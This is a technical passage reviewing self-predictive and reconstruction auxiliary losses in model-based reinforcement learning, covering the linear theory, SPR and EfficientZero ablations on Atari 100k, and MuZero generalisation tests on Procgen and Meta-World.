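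The table $P^{\pi}$ gives the probability of moving from each state to every state under the policy. An eigenvector of this table is a feature, one number per state, whose average value at the next step is its present value times a fixed number, the eigenvalue. In the example, the feature that is 1 for green and −1 for red has eigenvalue 0.8, so if the light is green now, the feature will average 0.8 at the next step. The eigenvalue is 0 for a light decided by coin toss and −1 for the original light, which always changes. The constant feature always has eigenvalue 1.

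Tang and colleagues proved that if $P^{\pi}$ is symmetric, so that each transition is as likely as its reverse, and the columns start at right angles with equal lengths, training never lowers

$$f(\Phi)=\operatorname{Trace}\left[\left(\Phi^{\top}P^{\pi}\Phi\right)^{\top}\left(\Phi^{\top}P^{\pi}\Phi\right)\right]$$

When the columns are eigenvectors, $f$ is the sum of their squared eigenvalues. It is largest at the $k$ eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have the largest absolute values, so training moves towards features whose future is most predictable from their present, though it may not reach the maximum. For example, a light that changes colour with probability 0.9 has eigenvalues 1 and −0.8. A single-number latent that starts at (0.9, 0.44) rotates to the constant, which is useless, while one that starts at (0.9, −0.44) rotates to (0.707, −0.707), which tells the colours apart. If it starts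 between these points, at about (0.998, −0.056), the best predictor is zero and training stalls. Tang and colleagues describe training that begins near the second eigenvector as ending at such a point. This contradicts their own theorem, because training never lowers $f$, which is 0.64 at the eigenvector and zero at the stalling point.

A more practical difficulty is that self-prediction favours whatever is predictable, whether or not it matters for reward. In the full light world, suppose the agent moves at random between the two positions. The eigenvalues of the four-state table are then 1 for the constant, −1 for the light, and 0 for two features that involve position. A latent with only two numbers maximises $f$ by storing the constant and the light, so it drops position even if all the reward comes from position. Showing the action to the predictor would not change this, because the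 action alone determines the next position.

Symmetry is a strong assumption. Breakout violates it, for example, because a lost life does not come back. In random environments without symmetry, Tang and colleagues found that $f$ usually rose well above its starting value, though not always steadily. They also built a three-state environment in which it hardly rose at all.

### Which latent states are good enough

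Tang and colleagues left rewards out. Ni and colleagues put them back and sorted encoders by what a latent state is sufficient to predict:

- *Value.* The encoder gives two situations the same latent state only if every action has the same best achievable return in both.
- *Self-prediction with reward.* The latent state and the action determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the next latent state.
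- *Observation prediction.* The latent state and the action determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the next observation, and the encoder can update the latent state from its previous value, the action and the new observation.

An encoder that meets the observation condition also meets the self-prediction condition, and one that meets the self-prediction condition also meets the value condition. The reverse is not true in either case. For example, suppose one situation gives a reward of 9 now and nothing afterwards, while another gives nothing now and leads to a situation with a value of 10. With a discount of 0.9, both have a value of 9, so an encoder trained on value alone may merge them, and no dynamics function could then predict what comes next.

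If an encoder meets the value condition and predicts its own next latent state, its latent state is also enough to predict the reward. Ni and colleagues derive the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the value of the present one. When the reward is at position 1, this correctly gives 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 for going to position 1 from position 1, and 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for going there from position 0. SPR therefore falls into the same class as EfficientZero, even though SPR doesn't predict rewards and EfficientZero does. Ni and colleagues list the class of MuZero's encoder as unknown, and they place PlaNet with the observation-predictive methods.

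In the light world, the differences are easy to compute. Suppose position 1 gives the reward, the observation is two numbers (position and light, each 0 or 1), and all four states are equally common. When a network cannot know a value, its best guess is 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25.

| What the latent state keeps | Self-prediction error | Reward error | Error in rebuilding the current observation |
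|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The light | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The position | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The self-prediction column is zero throughout. Once the reward loss has forced the latent state to include position, leaving out the light does not increase the self-prediction loss. The reconstruction loss penalises the omission until the state includes the light. Without the light, the state cannot be used to predict a later reward that depends on the light being green, however accurately it predicts future latent states.

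Reconstructing the current observation is sufficient only if the agent can see the whole state. A latent state could reproduce a single frame of Pong perfectly without encoding which way the ball is moving, but it could not then reliably predict the next frame.

### When each loss should help

Agents with self-prediction losses have often beaten agents with reconstruction losses, even though this ordering makes reconstruction look safer because it keeps everything. To explain this, Voelcker and colleagues added a value loss to the same linear setting with a fixed policy.

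When used alone, the reconstruction loss converges to the leading singular vectors of $P^{\pi}$, the features that best predict the next observation. Self-prediction alone tends towards the leading eigenvectors, the features that best predict their own future values. The two sets of vectors are the same if $P^{\pi}$ is symmetric. Earlier work had shown that when they differ, singular vectors are the best choice for an agent that knows nothing about the reward, so Voelcker and colleagues predicted that reconstruction would be the better loss when used alone.

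Voelcker and colleagues expected the ranking of the two losses to reverse when each is trained beside a value loss. In the earlier example, an agent moves at random, with a two-number latent and a reward for position. The value loss requires the latent to hold the constant and the position. Self-prediction gives no reason to change these, because the best guess at the next latent state is right on average. Reconstruction could still reduce its error by replacing position with the light, so it competes with the value loss for the second number. Voelcker and colleagues proved a general version. Beside a value loss, self-prediction always leaves at least one settling point with no value error, provided the reward depends on few enough eigenvectors. Reconstruction does not when those eigenvectors lie outside the leading singular vectors. They did not prove that training reaches the point with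 no value error, which weakens the result as an argument for self-prediction.

Voelcker and colleagues modelled a distraction as a second process that runs alongside the first and never affects the reward, such as a light when the reward depends only on position. Each eigenvalue of the combined process is the product of one eigenvalue from each process. Pure noise has only zero eigenvalues apart from the one for its constant feature, so it should take up little room in the latent state. A distraction with regular behaviour has large eigenvalues and can push out features that matter. They also predicted that scrambling the observations with an invertible matrix would harm self-prediction less than reconstruction, because the points where self-prediction settles adjust to the change.

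They tested these predictions with neural networks that learned to play MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 30 runs per setting.

| Prediction | Result on MinAtar |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction is better alone | Held clearly; self-prediction alone learned nothing useful in several games |
| Self-prediction is better beside a value loss | Held in three games of five |
| Self-prediction copes better with scrambled observations | Every method suffered badly; self-prediction recovered more in two games |
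| Self-prediction copes better with distractions | A small advantage in some games with random noise, and none with moving distractions |

The moving distractions were two copies of the game Freeway, played at random and appended to the screen of every game. Adding them stopped learning altogether in several cases. The theory correctly predicted that structured distractions do more damage than noise, but it did not reliably predict which loss would cope with them. Seaquest, the game with the rarest rewards, was another exception, because reconstruction alone did much better there than reconstruction combined with a value loss. A weak value signal may disturb the features more than it directs them.

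### Evidence from other agents

Ni and colleagues held the learning algorithm fixed and changed only the added loss. As the number of random-noise inputs to simulated robots rose from 16 to 256, scores fell much faster with observation prediction than with self-prediction. An agent with neither loss didn't have to predict the noise, yet it did worse than the one predicting observations. The linear theory gives noise almost no weight, so it doesn't explain that result. A plausible reason is that a network with limited data fits some of the noise.

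The order reversed on 20 small maze tasks that give a reward only on success. Agents that predicted observations learned fastest, followed by those with self-prediction, then those with neither. The mazes are deterministic and their observations contain little irrelevant detail, so observation prediction had few of its usual drawbacks.

The same experiments tested the remedies for collapse. In the robot tasks, letting the gradient flow through the target lowered returns and left the 50-dimensional latent states varying along far fewer dimensions. In the mazes, only the slow target encoder kept the number of dimensions up. Ni and colleagues had extended the theorem of Tang and colleagues to slow targets, but the extended version gives a plain stop-gradient the same guarantee, so it cannot explain why the stop-gradient was not enough in the mazes.

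The two losses also seem to teach different things. In *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with both losses on images of simulated robots, then froze its networks and fitted simple linear predictors to them. Self-prediction generally made the robot's current joint positions and speeds easier to recover from the latent state, while observation prediction generally made the next positions and speeds easier to predict from the latent state and action. Across 28 tasks, the agent with both losses averaged 626 points out of 1,000, against 615 without observation prediction and 608 without self-prediction. When they applied self-prediction directly to the shared representation, without small adapter layers, the average was 597, lower than with either loss removed. These differences are small,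 though they were larger on the hardest tasks.

*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a self-prediction loss was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. It argues that the loss helps the network retain information when the reward gives it little to learn from.

### What to expect from experiments

The linear results show which way an added loss pushes a network's features when the policy is fixed. They don't show how much this changes Atari scores, but they suggest where to look for an effect.

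Self-prediction should help most when rewards are rare or data is scarce. It should stop helping, or do harm, if an agent drops the stop-gradient and has no strong reward signal to prevent collapse. In an agent like EfficientZero, where reward, value and policy losses already shape the encoder, self-prediction should be a better addition than reconstruction. In Dreamer, where reconstruction supplies most of the training signal, removing it should hurt performance badly unless an equally informative signal replaces it. Irrelevant detail should hurt reconstruction more than self-prediction, although the MinAtar results make this the least certain of these predictions.

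A high score on the training reward does not show whether the latent state still encodes the light. Checking that requires testing the trained model on a reward it never saw. If the ordering of Ni and colleagues holds for large networks, a model trained with reconstruction should do better on this test than one trained with self-prediction, even when the two agents play equally well.

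## Ablation experiments on two hours of Atari play: SPR and EfficientZero

If a self-prediction loss helps most when experience is scarce, its effect should be easy to see on Atari 100k. Researchers at Microsoft Research and Mila built SPR, and researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of California, Berkeley built EfficientZero. Both groups retrained their agents without the loss, or without parts of it, to see how far the scores fell.

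### How SPR makes and checks its predictions

SPR stands for Self-Predictive Representations. It builds on Rainbow, which combines several improvements to deep Q-learning, a method in which a network estimates the return of each possible action and the agent favours the action with the highest estimate. Rainbow does not predict what the game will do next. Schwarzer and colleagues kept its training and gave the same network a second task, which uses short stretches of stored play:

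1. The online encoder, a three-layer convolutional network that training updates directly, turns the last four frames into a latent state $z_t$ of 64 × 7 × 7, or 3,136, numbers.
2. The transition model $h$ takes this state and the action that the agent really took, and predicts the next latent state. It then runs on its own output until it has predictions for five steps.
3. The target encoder computes latent states for the same five steps from the observations that really followed. No gradient flows through it.
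4. Projection heads map the predicted and the target states to shorter vectors, and one further layer, the predictor, transforms the predicted side again. The results are $\hat y_{t+k}$ for the prediction and $\tilde y_{t+k}$ for the target.
5. The loss compares the directions of the two vectors at each step and adds up the results:

$$L_{\text{SPR}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{\tilde y_{t+k}\cdot\hat y_{t+k}}{\lVert\tilde y_{t+k}\rVert\,\lVert\hat y_{t+k}\rVert}$$

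Each term is the cosine of the angle between prediction and target, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The lowest possible loss is therefore −5. Training minimises Rainbow's loss plus twice this one.

SPR never plans with its transition model, so any gains must come from better features in the layers that both losses train. These layers include the encoder, which has only about 80,000 of the network's three to four million parameters, and the first layer of Rainbow's Q-learning head, which SPR reuses as its projection head. The added loss therefore trains much more of the agent than the encoder alone.

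The full version of SPR also uses image augmentation. Before encoding an observation, it randomly shifts the image by up to four pixels and slightly changes the brightness, so the prediction has to hold regardless of the shift. With augmentation, the target encoder doesn't need to lag behind the online encoder, so only the version without augmentation uses a slow-moving target. Schwarzer and colleagues tested nine update speeds for the target encoder on ten games and got the best results when it was a copy of the current online encoder. They suspect that the lag is unnecessary because the Q-learning loss already works against collapse.

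### Separating the loss from the augmentation

SPR reached a mean human-normalised score of 0.704 and a median of 0.415. The paper's main result is that this median is 55% higher than the 0.268 achieved by DrQ, the best earlier agent. DrQ differs from SPR in several ways, so Rainbow run with SPR's settings and random seeds is a fairer comparison. Schwarzer and colleagues ran this control with and without augmentation. Each cell in the table below gives the mean, then the median.

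| | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 0.240, 0.204 | 0.480, 0.346 |
| Rainbow with self-prediction (SPR) | 0.463, 0.307 | 0.704, 0.415 |

Self-prediction adds 0.22 to the mean with or without augmentation, and augmentation adds 0.24 with or without self-prediction, so their effects on the mean are independent and about equal. Self-prediction adds less to the median, 0.10 without augmentation and 0.07 with it. SPR's median is 20% higher than the augmented Rainbow's, a much smaller gain than the headline figure.

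Further ablations changed the loss itself. All of these agents use augmentation.

| Variant | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, predicting five steps | 0.704 | 0.415 |
| Predicting one step | 0.570 | 0.301 |
| No prediction in time, only matching augmented views of the same moment | 0.507 | 0.271 |
| No stop-gradient | 0.515 | 0.278 |
| No projection heads or predictor | 0.437 | 0.171 |
| Unnormalised squared error | 0.047 | 0.040 |
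| Rainbow, no added loss | 0.480 | 0.346 |

Most of the gain in the mean disappears when the model predicts only one step ahead, and nearly all of it disappears when the model predicts nothing about the future. Schwarzer and colleagues also tried other depths and found that scores rose consistently up to about five steps. Predicting several steps ahead therefore seems to matter more than making the encoder invariant to small shifts of the image. Contrastive losses, which also push the latent states of different observations apart, did little better than Rainbow. The contrastive variant with the highest mean predicted five steps ahead and had a mean of 0.506 and a median of only 0.172.

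With the unnormalised loss, the agent's mean score was 0.047, barely above random play and far below its score with the loss left out. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute this to collapse, which other researchers had found in an earlier agent with the same kind of loss. At the same weight, the squared error may also have overwhelmed the Q-learning loss, because it grows with the size of the latent states, while a cosine cannot exceed 1.

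Removing the stop-gradient did much less damage than the paper's word "catastrophically" suggests. The mean of 0.515 is still slightly above Rainbow's, though the median is below Rainbow's median. Total collapse would have left the agent unable to play, so the Q-learning loss probably kept some information in the latent states, as the theory of collapse predicts.

The same variants also show why the mean and median scores should be interpreted carefully. The one-step and non-temporal agents score higher than Rainbow on the mean but lower on the median, so a reader who looked only at medians would conclude that a shallow self-prediction loss does harm.

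### How much the scores vary by chance

A year later, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how much chance alone can change these figures. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, they trained SPR and four other agents 100 times on each of the 26 games. They then drew small sets of runs from this pool, treated each set as a separate published experiment, and compared the results.

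Median scores varied a great deal. With five runs per game, a common number in published work, the 95% confidence interval for SPR's advantage over DrQ ran from −0.09 to 0.18. A reliable median takes an estimated 50 to 100 runs, more than most projects can manage. Even the medians of two sets of 100 runs of the same agent could differ by 20%. The expected median also depends on the number of runs. For SPR, it differs by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, more than a third of SPR's advantage over a version of DrQ with standard settings.

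Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean instead, the average of the middle half of all runs on all games. It ignores extreme scores, as the median does, but uses far more of the data and so varies less. Comparisons between papers can also mislead because researchers have measured scores in different ways. CURL's reported scores came from a procedure that involved taking a maximum over evaluations. CURL had been reported to beat DER, a version of Rainbow tuned for small amounts of data, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by the same procedure, it came out far ahead of CURL.

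By these standards, SPR's median gain of 0.07 over the augmented Rainbow, from ten runs, is weak evidence on its own, as is the gap between its one-step and non-temporal variants. The gain in the mean is more convincing because it is nearly the same size with and without augmentation. Agarwal and colleagues found that SPR's advantage over DER is real, although experiments with 5 to 15 runs would often fail to detect it.

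### What EfficientZero changed in MuZero

Ye and colleagues ran their own version of MuZero on Atari 100k, and it scored a mean of 0.562 and a median of 0.227, both below SPR's. They attribute the low scores to three weaknesses, the first being that MuZero's training gives the dynamics network too little supervision.

Rewards are often zero, and the value and policy targets depend on the agent's own estimates, which are poor early in training. The next observation provides much more information. EfficientZero's encoder turns it into 2,304 numbers (6 × 6 × 64) at every step, whether or not the agent scores.

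The consistency loss makes use of this. At each of the five steps that the dynamics network runs forward in training, the loss compares the predicted state $\hat s_{t+k}$ with the state $s_{t+k}$ that the encoder computes from the real observation:

$$L_{\text{cons}}=-\cos\Big(P_2\big(P_1(\hat s_{t+k})\big),\ \text{sg}\big[P_1(s_{t+k})\big]\Big)$$

$P_1$ is a projection network that both branches share, $P_2$ is a predictor on the prediction side only, and sg marks the stop-gradient. Ye and colleagues chose the branch with the real observation as the target because it should describe the situation more accurately. The loss has a weight of 2, compared with 1 for the reward and policy losses and 0.25 for the value loss.

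EfficientZero's self-prediction loss is the same as SPR's apart from small details. Unlike SPR, EfficientZero searches with the dynamics network that the loss trains, so the loss can improve play by giving the agent better features, a better model to plan with, or both.

Ye and colleagues made two other changes:

- *Value prefix.* In Pong, it is easy to see that a paddle will miss the ball and hard to say at which step the point will be lost. EfficientZero therefore predicts the sum of rewards up to each step instead of each reward separately. On a fixed set of Pong games, predicting rewards separately fitted the training data better but made much larger errors on new data after five steps.
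- *Off-policy correction.* The later moves of an old stored game reflect a weaker policy. EfficientZero uses five real rewards from a recent game, four once the game is 30,000 training steps old and three after 60,000, and then adds a value from a fresh search. In Up N Down, this cut the average error of the value targets from 0.657 to 0.569.

### Removing one change at a time

| Agent | Mean | Median |
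|---|---|---|
| MuZero, as Ye and colleagues implemented it | 0.562 | 0.227 |
| EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| Without the consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| Without the value prefix | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| Without the off-policy correction | 1.475 | 0.836 |

The paper's text gives 1.904 and 1.160 for the full agent, but the scores it reports for individual games work out to the figures in the table.

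Removing the consistency loss lowers EfficientZero's mean score by 1.06, more than twice as much as removing either of the other two changes. The three drops add up to 1.99, but EfficientZero's mean is only 1.38 higher than MuZero's, so the changes must reinforce one another. The consistency loss therefore adds 1.06 when the other two changes are already present. Without it, those two raise MuZero's mean by only 0.32.

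The agent scored higher with the loss in 21 of the 26 games. Ye and colleagues write that results without the loss are much poorer in every game, but their table shows the agent without it scoring slightly higher in Alien, BattleZone, Chopper Command and Private Eye, and the same in Freeway. If the loss made no difference and each of the 25 games without a tie were a coin toss, a split at least this lopsided in the loss's favour would come up about once in 2,200 trials. The agent beats the human reference in 14 games with the loss and in four without it.

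Two of the exceptions suggest that a self-prediction loss does not help an agent explore. In Freeway, every version of the agent, including MuZero, scored exactly 21.8, as did all three runs of the full agent. In Private Eye, which is hard to explore, every version scored about 100 points or less, against a human reference of 69,571. The loss can help an agent learn more from what it has seen, so it may help with rewards that are rare but within reach, but not with rewards the agent never finds.

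### Redrawing the screen from a frozen network

To see how the consistency loss had changed the network, Ye and colleagues froze two agents, one trained with the loss and one without it. They then trained a decoder, with the encoder's layers in reverse order, to reconstruct the screen from the latent states. The decoder did not affect the agents.

The decoder redrew the screen well from the encoder's state for the present moment, whether or not the agent was trained with the consistency loss. From the states that the dynamics network predicted one to five steps ahead, it could redraw the basic contents of the screen only for the agent trained with the loss. Ye and colleagues conclude that without the loss, the predicted states drift away from the kind of state that the encoder produces.

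This does not prove that the predicted states of the agent trained without the loss lack the information. The decoder seems to have been trained on encoder states, and MuZero's training does not require the dynamics network to represent states in the same way as the encoder. It only requires the prediction function to produce the right reward, value and policy from both. A decoder trained on one representation may therefore fail on the other, even if the other contains just as much information. The evidence also consists of sample images, with no measure of error.

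Even so, the test bears on how much of the world an agent models. Neither agent's training required it to be able to redraw the screen, yet the encoder trained only on reward, value and policy kept enough detail to do so. With the consistency loss, much of that detail also survived five steps of prediction. In theory, the loss allows a network to drop anything that doesn't affect the agent's rewards, but in this case the network kept at least the visible layout of the game.

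### Breakout and the three runs

EfficientZero's mean depends heavily on one game. It averaged 414.1 points in Breakout, where random play earns 1.7 and the human reference is 30.5, so Breakout's share of the mean over 26 games is

$$\frac{1}{26}\cdot\frac{414.1-1.7}{30.5-1.7}=\frac{14.32}{26}\approx0.55$$

Breakout accounts for 28% of EfficientZero's mean human-normalized score of 1.943, but the consistency loss still raises the mean when Breakout is excluded. Over the other 25 games, the full agent's mean is 1.45 and that of the agent without the loss is 0.59. The ratio is 2.5, slightly more than the 2.2 with Breakout included.

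The paper also reports inconsistent Breakout scores for the agent without the consistency loss, 237.4 points in the main ablation and 12.0 in a smaller test on eight games. With the lower score, the agent's mean over all games would be 0.58 instead of 0.88, and its median would stay at 0.340. The main table may therefore understate the effect of the loss.

Ye and colleagues trained the full agent three times per game. Some games varied widely between runs. In Asterix, the three agents scored 18,422, 43,220 and 15,031. Their table of individual runs makes it possible to score each run as if it were the whole experiment:

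| Run | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.92 | 1.16 |
| Second | 1.99 | 0.91 |
| Third | 1.92 | 1.09 |

The mean is steady across the three runs, but the median falls below the human reference in the second. With 26 games, the median is the average of the thirteenth and fourteenth scores, which EfficientZero gets in Pong and Qbert. The claim that it was the first agent above the human median on so little data therefore depends on a narrow margin in two games. The claim about the consistency loss is much better supported, since the median without it, 0.340, is far below the medians of all three runs.

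Ye and colleagues also computed confidence intervals with tools published by Agarwal and colleagues. EfficientZero beat the earlier agents on all four measures, including the interquartile mean. The intervals were based on three runs, and Agarwal and colleagues had found that intervals from three runs are too narrow. Ye and colleagues also compared EfficientZero only with other groups' agents, so they gave no interval for the effect of removing the consistency loss.

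### Augmentation and the MuZero baseline

EfficientZero augments images as part of its consistency loss, using the same kind of small shifts and brightness changes as SPR. Removing the loss therefore also removes the augmentation, which alone had doubled the mean score of Schwarzer and colleagues' Rainbow agent. To separate the two effects, Ye and colleagues kept the loss and dropped the augmentation on eight games.

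| Game | Loss and augmentation | Loss only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,219 | 13,884 | 1,350 |
| Breakout | 389 | 365 | 12 |
| Demon Attack | 10,537 | 8,730 | 5,974 |
| Gopher | 2,829 | 1,824 | 1,155 |
| Pong | 19.8 | 13.9 | −8.5 |
| Qbert | 15,269 | 14,286 | 2,305 |
| Seaquest | 1,321 | 1,125 | 460 |
| Up N Down | 10,238 | 16,380 | 3,040 |

The agent with only the self-prediction loss beat the agent with neither the loss nor augmentation in all eight games, usually by a wide margin. Adding augmentation improved results in six of the eight, mostly by much less. Ye and colleagues conclude that the gain comes essentially from the self-prediction loss, and the table supports this for these games. But the table has no agent with augmentation alone, so it doesn't show how much of the gain augmentation would have brought on its own.

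DeepMind had not tuned MuZero for two hours of play, so Ye and colleagues wrote their own version as a baseline and ran it with EfficientZero's settings. These include much smaller networks than the original MuZero's, with one residual block in the dynamics network instead of 16, because the team found that small networks were sufficient with so little data. Settings that suit EfficientZero need not suit MuZero, and a separately tuned baseline might have scored higher than 0.562. The ablated agents have the same disadvantage because they also ran with settings chosen for the complete agent.

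Even with the self-prediction loss, EfficientZero scored lower than SPR, which uses no search, in nine of the 26 games. SPR averaged 1,821 points against EfficientZero's 296 in Frostbite, and 3,276 against 724 in Kangaroo. A lack of self-prediction can't explain MuZero's weakness in Frostbite, because adding the loss raised its score only from 249 to 296, while DER reached 867 without the loss. Something else in how MuZero learns or explores must limit its score there.

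### A second implementation

Niu, Pu and colleagues (2023) checked the ablation by repeating it with their own code in *LightZero*, a library that implements nine relatives of AlphaZero and MuZero. They trained each agent five times on six Atari games. One agent was plain MuZero with only the consistency loss added. Ye and colleagues had not tested this combination, because their ablations always started from the complete agent.

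Adding only the loss clearly improved MuZero in five of the six games and made no difference in Ms. Pacman. The loss had also mattered little there in the original experiment, where the full agent scored 1,281 points and the agent without the loss scored 1,090. This supports the main finding and shows that the loss can help without EfficientZero's other changes.

Those other changes did less well. Adding the value prefix helped only in Ms. Pacman and Breakout, although removing it had halved the median score in Ye and colleagues' ablation. In a maze task where the agent earns a reward only when it reaches the goal, MuZero with the consistency loss came close to the best possible score, but plain MuZero and the agent with both the loss and the value prefix made no real progress. Niu and colleagues suggest that the value prefix may be harder to predict than the reward in such a setting. They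 left out the off-policy correction, saying that it brought limited benefit and took a lot of time.

They also found that the loss's usefulness depends on the kind of observation the agent receives. Removing the loss caused a large drop in performance in Pong, where the agent sees images. The loss gave only a minor advantage in LunarLander, where the agent receives a short list of numbers such as its position and speed. Ye and colleagues had used the same factor to explain the mixed effects that de Vries and colleagues found. A network that starts from a few meaningful numbers has less to learn about representing its situation, so an additional training signal helps it less.

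### Larger amounts of data

All of Ye and colleagues' published ablation scores come from two hours of play. They briefly remark that with more play, the consistency loss can still speed up training significantly, the value prefix seems to help mainly early on, and the off-policy correction isn't necessary.

They give no scores with this remark, and faster training does not necessarily mean better final play. The original MuZero had none of these changes and reached a median of about 20 times the human reference after ten years of play per game. If the consistency loss only speeds up learning, the gap it opens in two hours should narrow as the agent plays more. If it also gives the search a more accurate model than training on reward, value and policy alone can produce, some of the gap should remain however long the agent trains. Distinguishing these possibilities would require running the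 same ablation at several amounts of data, from two hours up to the years of play that MuZero trained on.

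## Ablation experiments on new levels, new tasks and board games

Ye and colleagues tested EfficientZero on the games it had trained on, after two hours of play. In the same month, November 2021, Anand, Walker and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether added losses help MuZero play levels it has never seen and carry out tasks it was never rewarded for, in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. They trained each agent on 30 million frames per game, 75 times as many as Atari 100k allows, so their results also show whether the losses still help when data is less scarce.

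### New levels and new tasks

Suppose the agent in the light world has learned to collect its reward at position 1. We could give it a new level by moving it to a longer room with different wallpaper, where the same kind of spot still gives the reward. The layout and appearance change, but the rules and the source of reward stay the same. We could also give it a new task by keeping the room and starting to reward the agent for a green light, which changes only the reward function.

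Anand and colleagues distinguish procedural generalisation, which is success on new levels, from task generalisation, which is success on new tasks. An agent that has memorised its training levels will fail on new ones, and an agent whose model keeps only the information the old reward required may fail on a new task, even in a familiar room.

### Three losses on unseen levels

Procgen is a set of 16 Atari-style games. A program generates their maps, terrain and backgrounds, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Anand and colleagues used the hard setting with 500 training levels. They rescaled each game's scores so that its reference minimum is 0 and its reference maximum is 1, then averaged over the games. An agent can score below 0.

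They started from MuZero Reanalyse and added one loss at a time to its five-step unrolling:

- *Reconstruction.* The loss is the decoder's average error over all pixels plus its error on the worst pixel, so the decoder can't neglect a small object by getting the background right.
- *Contrastive.* The network must pick out the latent state that really followed from a batch that also contains states from unrelated moments. A collapsed encoder would fail at this, because all the candidates would look alike.
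- *Self-prediction.* This is SPR's loss, which uses no unrelated states.

None of the three uses image augmentation, so this comparison avoids the main difficulty with EfficientZero's ablation.

The team also built a Q-learning agent with MuZero's network, code and replay but no search. A second version also did no search, but it learned a five-step model of reward and value like MuZero's, which could improve its features. The table gives the median of three runs, or five for plain MuZero and MuZero with reconstruction.

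| Agent | Training levels | Unseen levels | Lowest and highest run, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.35–0.37 |
| Q-learning with a model | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44–0.47 |
| Q-learning with a model and reconstruction | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.45–0.54 |
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.48–0.55 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.54–0.75 |
| MuZero with the contrastive loss | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.61–0.65 |
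| MuZero with self-prediction | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.57–0.64 |

All three losses improved MuZero on unseen levels, and MuZero with the contrastive loss needed only 10 million frames to match plain MuZero's final score. Reconstruction helped the Q-learning agent about as much as it helped MuZero, raising their scores by 0.09 and 0.07, and the Q-learning agent then scored higher than plain MuZero. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from better features, which an agent can use without looking ahead. The evidence is thin, though, because one of the three Q-learning runs with reconstruction scored 0.45, no better than without it.

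The effects of the losses also varied widely between games. In Chaser, either the contrastive or the self-prediction loss raised MuZero's score on unseen levels from 0.24 to 0.89. In Plunder, either loss raised it from 0.17 to more than 0.9. These two games account for about 65% of each loss's average gain. Reconstruction did not help in either game, but over the other 14 it has the highest average, 0.64, against 0.60 for the contrastive and self-prediction losses and 0.54 for plain MuZero. The ranking in the table therefore depends on Chaser and Plunder. In Dodgeball, the contrastive loss cut the score from 0.77 to 0.29 and self-prediction cut it to 0.41, with similar falls on the training levels.

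### Why the gain was surprising

Anand and colleagues attached a decoder to plain MuZero without letting it influence the agent, and compared its pictures of two games, Chaser and Climber, with those from the agent trained to reconstruct. The agent trained to reconstruct captured more detail, such as the positions of the characters and enemies. In Chaser, its model could still locate the player's character five steps ahead, while plain MuZero had precise information about the character only for the present moment.

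They found this somewhat surprising, because the argument for value equivalence is that a model needs to capture only what matters for the task. They suggest that in complex, varied environments even the task-relevant dynamics may be hard to learn from reward alone.

This doesn't contradict the theorems, which don't cover how a network learns. Value equivalence is also defined only for the environments in which it is applied. Suppose every training level has its own background. A network could get all the values right by recognising the background and recalling that level's value, but it would be useless on a level with a new background. On the training levels, it would be as value-equivalent as a network that tracks the enemies. A loss that penalises errors in predicting what happens next favours the network that tracks the enemies.

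The reconstructed images are weaker evidence than the scores. In Climber, reconstruction raised the score on unseen levels from 0.42 to 0.76. In Chaser, it also improved the images, but the score stayed at 0.24. The two losses that solved Chaser do not reconstruct the screen, so the agent did not need a more detailed model of the screen there.

### The number of training levels

Anand and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10 levels, 100 levels and an unlimited supply. These are the scores on unseen levels:

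| Training levels | MuZero | Contrastive | Reconstruction | Self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

With 10 training levels, plain MuZero scored 0.73 in training and 0.07 on unseen levels, so almost nothing it learned carried over, and the added losses barely helped. A network can memorise what happens next in ten levels as easily as it can memorise their values. With 100 or more levels, the gains from the added losses are large. Anand and colleagues conclude that researchers who test only on single, fixed games may overlook methods that would matter a great deal in more varied games.

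With unlimited levels, the agent can't gain by memorising, and training scores and test scores measure the same thing. The losses still raised scores by 0.12 to 0.25, so besides discouraging memorising, they must also help the network learn from the levels it plays, even after 30 million frames. In a separate comparison of agents with equal training scores, those with an added loss generally did better on unseen levels, which suggests that the losses also help with generalisation.

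The ranking of the three losses is not reliable. Anand and colleagues ran each agent only once with 10 levels and once with 100, and once or twice with unlimited levels. Reconstruction came first in two rows and last of the three in another.

### New goals and new rewards for a robot arm

Meta-World is a suite of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, scored by how often the arm succeeds. In its ML-1 benchmark, the task stays the same, such as pushing an object, but the goal moves to a place the agent has not seen. MuZero succeeded on every attempt at all three ML-1 tasks and Q-learning on at least 97.5%, so an added loss could not raise MuZero's success rate.

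ML-45 is much harder. The agent trains on 45 tasks, here from camera images, and then must perform new ones with different reward functions. Anand and colleagues tested it on the new tasks before it had practiced them, and again after 10 million frames of practice.

| Agent | Training tasks | New tasks, no practice | New tasks, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |
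| MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 74.9% | 18.5% | 81.7% |
| MuZero with the contrastive loss | 57.5% | 12.5% | 77.3% |
| MuZero with self-prediction | 54.4% | 16.0% | 77.2% |

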